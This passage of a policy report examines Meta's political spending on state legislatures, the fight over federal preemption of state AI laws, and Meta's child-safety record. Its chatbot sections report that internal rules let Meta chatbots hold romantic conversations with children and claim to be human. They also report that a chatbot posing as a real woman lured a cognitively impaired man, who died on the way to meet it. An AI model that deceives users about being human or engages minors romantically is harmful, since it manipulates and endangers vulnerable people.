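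President Donald Trump then tried to act without Congress by signing an executive order on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the funding from a federal broadband programme. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

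The White House seemed to accept that it needed Congress, and on 20 March 2026 published a framework asking it for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules already override state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict, but neither the framework nor the proposed statement is a statute.

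Fortune (2026) reported that six months after Trump's order, states were regulating AI more, although legislators had moved away from their broadest earlier proposals.

The leading bill in Congress is now the FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. A draft they released in June would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those are largely the subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. States could still protect minors, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, and apply their general laws to AI companies.

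On 19 November, after the midterms, Trahan proposed a weaker kind of preemption. Her federal "floor" would set a minimum and let states keep stricter laws, which would leave much of the patchwork of state laws in place.

As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law overriding state AI rules. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state rules to survive but think a federal standard is possible. Trump could veto any bill a Democratic Congress passed, so a standard would probably need support from both parties.

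### Why Meta would want friendly statehouses either way

The timing suggests that Meta created ATEP partly in case preemption fails, though its stated reason is the patchwork of state laws. If Congress doesn't override those laws, state legislators who favour the industry can still weaken bills or vote them down. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the industry's congressional super PACs were looking for "kindred spirits" who would vote consistently. The same approach would suit a company that can't predict which state bills will come up in 2027.

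State allies would be useful to Meta even if preemption succeeded. The FRONTIER Act would not stop states from passing child-safety rules for chatbots, and its three areas don't include data centre construction or taxes on social media. These issues affect Meta at least as much as SB 53 does. Under Trahan's floor, state legislators would matter even more, because they would decide how far to go beyond the federal minimum.

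Stopping state bills could also weaken the case for preemption, which depends on states passing many conflicting laws. The more bills Meta's allies stopped, the less reason Congress would have to override the rest.

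## Meta's child-safety record and the arguments over its spending

ATEP promised to put parents in charge of their children's apps and AI at an awkward time for Meta. On 14 August 2025, forty days before the launch, Reuters revealed internal rules that had allowed Meta's chatbots to flirt with children.

### What the chatbot rules allowed

When staff and contractors built and trained Meta's chatbots, they used the rules, a document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", to decide which replies were acceptable. The rules covered Meta AI, the company's general assistant, and the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the two articles, which were part of the work that won the reporters a Pulitzer Prize.

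Under the rules, a chatbot could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". One sample reply for role-play with a minor was about leading the child to a bed. In another example, a chatbot praised the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. The rules did forbid describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also described the examples as not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", but this is a weak defence because Meta still considered them acceptable.

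Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed the passages on children only after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Horwitz that those passages were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and admitted that Meta had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. Meta kept the provisions that let chatbots give false information or engage in romantic role-play with adults, and it declined to share the revised document.

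The rules are hard to describe as "erroneous" because Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved them. Legal and public policy staff also help oversee the company's political contributions, according to Meta's policy on political engagement. There is no evidence that the same people did both.

The document can't show how often chatbots talked to children this way, but there is other evidence that some did. In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal found Meta's chatbots engaging in sexual role-play, according to a news story carried by LexisNexis. The story also quotes Nick Clegg, Meta's former head of global affairs, who worried that sexual conversations could become teenagers' main use of AI companions. "Is that really what we want these products to be known for?" Clegg asked. Two people told Reuters that Zuckerberg had scolded managers for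 launching companions too cautiously and had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on that account, which is weaker evidence than the document because its sources are unnamed.

The second Reuters article was about an adult, whom parental controls would not have helped. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old with cognitive impairments, died in March 2025 after falling on the way to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot that had repeatedly claimed to be a real woman and had given him an address. The rules did not prohibit chatbots from claiming to be human.

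### How officials responded

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on crime, opened an investigation the next day. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), he gave Zuckerberg until 19 September to hand over every draft of the rules and records of who had approved the changes to them. After a hearing that month, Hawley demanded documents from other AI companies too, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, also wrote to Meta. His letter, on his office's website, refers to one he sent Zuckerberg about chatbots in September 2023.

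On 25 August, attorneys general from 42 states and two territories wrote to about a dozen AI companies. Kwame Raoul, the Democratic attorney general of Illinois, co-led the bipartisan group, according to his office's *Attorney General Raoul Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025). The signatories argued that companies are "the most immediate line of defense" because they can see how children use their products, Quartz reported. The attorneys general also admitted that governments had been too slow to address social media's harm to children, and promised not to repeat the mistake, according to the South Carolina Attorney General (2025).

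In September the Federal Trade Commission voted 3–0 to order seven companies, including Meta and its subsidiary Instagram, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots for harm to children. The FTC (2025) issued the orders under its power to conduct studies without a specific law enforcement purpose, so they did not accuse Meta of breaking the law. It is unclear what the FTC or Hawley has since concluded about the company.

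ATEP can do little about some of these officials. A state attorney general can sue under existing consumer law no matter who controls the legislature, and according to the August letter, the companies had a legal obligation to children as consumers. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $16.7 billion to settle a separate case with 47 states, the District of Columbia and US territories over social media addiction, not chatbots, according to Meyer and Nguyen's *10 Things States Should Do with the Meta Settlement Money* (2026).

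### What Meta changed

In October 2025, Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, promised new controls for parents in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*. Parents would be able to turn off their teenagers' one-to-one chats with AI characters, which are chatbots with a persona, or block particular characters. They would also see the topics their teenagers discussed with the characters and with Meta AI, but they could not turn off Meta AI itself.

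The announcement also said that teenagers could already use only characters focused on subjects such as education, sports and hobbies, and that the characters' replies were supposed to meet the standard of a film for viewers aged 13 and over. In April 2026, after an agreement with the MPA, the film industry's trade association, Meta added a note that the association had neither rated nor endorsed its settings.

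On 23 January 2026, before the controls over characters were ready, Meta went further and said it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide until it had built a new version. The suspension also covered people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's software flagged as suspected teenagers. Those affected could still use Meta AI.

The suspension probably protected teenagers more than any of the parental controls did, but it did not put parents in charge. Meta made the decision for every family, including those who had no objection to the characters.

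Most of the later tools concern Meta AI:

- In April 2026 parents gained a view of their teenagers' AI topics within Meta's apps.
- In July Meta said it would alert parents if a teenager's AI chats suggested a risk of suicide, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026).
- On 5 October Meta extended supervision to the separate Meta AI app, as Hutchinson reported in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026).
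- On 29 October Meta announced alerts for parents whose teenagers repeatedly search for self-harm content on Facebook, and notices about conversations with Meta AI, according to Bell's *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content* (2026).

A parent who turns on supervision in the Meta AI app can see the topics a teenager has asked about over the past seven days but can't read the conversations. This gives teenagers some privacy, but it also hides the chatbot's answers, which were what the 2025 rules got wrong. It isn't clear whether Meta has let teenagers use AI characters again.

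Legislators have some reason to be wary of voluntary measures from Meta. A later Reuters investigation, also on the Pulitzer page, found an internal "playbook" for slowing down laws that would force the company to verify all its advertisers. The plan was to offer voluntary verification a year before the expected rules, then ask regulators for time to let it work. These documents were about scam advertising and don't show that Meta used the same tactic on child safety. Still, if Meta asks a legislator to wait and see how its parental controls work, the legislator would have grounds to set a deadline.

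### Age checks in the app store

Meta's preferred law for children would make app stores check ages and get parents' approval, steps that would come before any of these controls apply. Apple or Google runs the app store on most phones.

Meta argues that parents could then approve and oversee their teenagers' apps "in one place", instead of following a different procedure for each app and state. That would be convenient for a family with several children and dozens of apps. A check in the store could also reduce false ages, because a parent setting up a child's phone has less reason to lie than the child does. Meta evidently can't rely on the ages people enter, since it already uses software to find teenagers who claim to be adults.

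The obvious objection to the proposal is that it moves a legal duty from Meta to Apple and Google. Meta's self-interest doesn't make it a bad idea, but the proposal also doesn't address how chatbots are designed. A parent who approves WhatsApp so that a child can message relatives also gives the child access to Meta AI, and the app store doesn't control what the chatbot tells the child.

An age check would not have prevented the 2025 scandal either, because Meta's rules allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations even with users the rules described as children. The FTC asked companies how they approve characters, make money from engagement and test for harm, all of which only a chatbot's maker controls.

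A state could require parental approval in the app store and also regulate chatbots directly, as California did with SB 243. A legislator could therefore fully agree with ATEP's aim for parents and still vote for a bill like AB 1064, which Meta probably opposed.

### Critics and defenders

Direct criticism of Meta's committees seems rarer than criticism of AI super PACs in general, and the clearest examples come from Democrats. After the New York Times reported on Meta's $65 million in February 2026, Reed Showalter, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Illinois, wrote that "we can't afford more corrupt politicians bought by Big Tech". Meta's committee was active in state races, not in his, so he was objecting to corporate political money on principle. Common Dreams (2026), which reported the remark, wrongly described Meta's targets in Illinois and Texas as congressional races. An activist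 account called OilPACTracker predicted that Meta's money would become a liability for candidates once voters knew about it.

Among AI policy groups, CivAI's Lucas Hansen was surprised at launch by how hard the industry was fighting modest rules.

Hawley's first letter and the attorneys general's letter came before ATEP existed, so they don't show what the senders think of it. The same is true of the appeal that child-safety and AI safety groups made to Congress in May 2025. Common Sense Media (2025), a children's advocacy group, led the appeal with Encode, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance. In all, 77 groups urged Congress to reject the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Their position conflicts with ATEP's purpose, but they were addressing the moratorium bill.

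Campaign-finance watchdogs have mostly commented on AI super PACs as a whole. Public Citizen has compared them to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. As Sledge describes the model, a group builds a huge fund, punishes candidates who oppose its preferred rules and rewards allies in both parties. ATEP had the fund and the two-party structure, but none of its documented spending went to punishing candidates.

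Tiffany Muller, president of End Citizens United, told The Texas Tribune in the spring of 2026 that AI super PACs were "expecting a return on that investment". Meta's policy states that the company makes no campaign contribution "with the expectation that Meta will receive something in return". This rules out a bargain with a candidate, but a company can still expect to do better under legislators it helped elect. The same policy page states that Meta supports state candidates aligned with its priorities.

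Meta still defends ATEP mainly by arguing against a patchwork of state laws. At the launch, Brian Rice also said that state lawmakers were "uniquely positioned to ensure that America remains a global technology leader", according to Axios, and Brian Baker made a similar patriotic appeal. Neither addressed the chatbot rules in those statements.

Daniel Castro, whose think tank works with Meta, agreed that state laws were a growing threat to AI companies. Some candidates backed by other AI super PACs hold similar views independently of Meta. Jace Yarbrough, a Republican running for Congress in Texas with Leading the Future's support, told The Texas Tribune that the AI race was "critical for us to win".

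### Whether the money changes how legislators act

Two experts quoted in The Texas Tribune disagreed about how AI money affects Congress. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, said that policymakers "across the board" would probably listen to an industry that had spent heavily and might spend again, and that some might be afraid to anger it. Brian Roberts, the University of Texas political scientist, said, in effect, that the money goes to candidates who already agree with the industry. He added that new members may have little influence, and that much depends on which party holds the majority and who sits on which committee.

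Roberts and Vandewalker can both be right, because Roberts was describing the candidates who receive money, while Vandewalker was also including the rest of the legislature. A super PAC could support only its allies and still make other legislators nervous. Paul Jorgensen, who studies campaign finance at the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley, sided more firmly with Vandewalker, saying that AI money would "absolutely" influence decisions in Congress.

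Vandewalker's argument should be stronger in the states, where a threat costs less to carry out. Leading the Future's Republican arm had spent about $747,000 on one Texas congressional candidate, Chris Gober, by late February. Meta reportedly spent about $142,000 on Paul Kendrick in Illinois, less than a fifth as much. At that rate, ATEP's original $45 million would have paid for more than 300 such campaigns, and the $23 million left after the refunds for about 160. A state legislator would have good reason to worry if Meta opposed them.

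ATEP's money can frighten legislators only if they think Meta will use it against them. So far, Meta has given them little reason to expect that, and it took back almost half of the money before the election.

Roberts's argument fits Meta's spending in Texas better than in Illinois. The Texas House incumbents Meta backed were more established than the newcomers Roberts had in mind, but he would expect them to matter less now that their party has lost the majority. The Illinois candidates who favoured stricter technology rules were hardly "kindred spirits", and any goodwill Meta hoped to gain from them is closer to what Vandewalker described.

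Attacks funded by an unpopular donor could also help their target. Alex Bores told CNN in February 2026 that Leading the Future's attacks were helping his campaign, because voters who had never heard of him were getting in touch. He still lost in June, but Meta would face a similar risk if it attacked the sponsor of a chatbot bill, who could respond by citing Meta's own rules on romantic conversations with children. Legislators therefore probably fear Meta's money least on child safety and more on subjects that voters follow less closely, such as incident reporting by AI developers.
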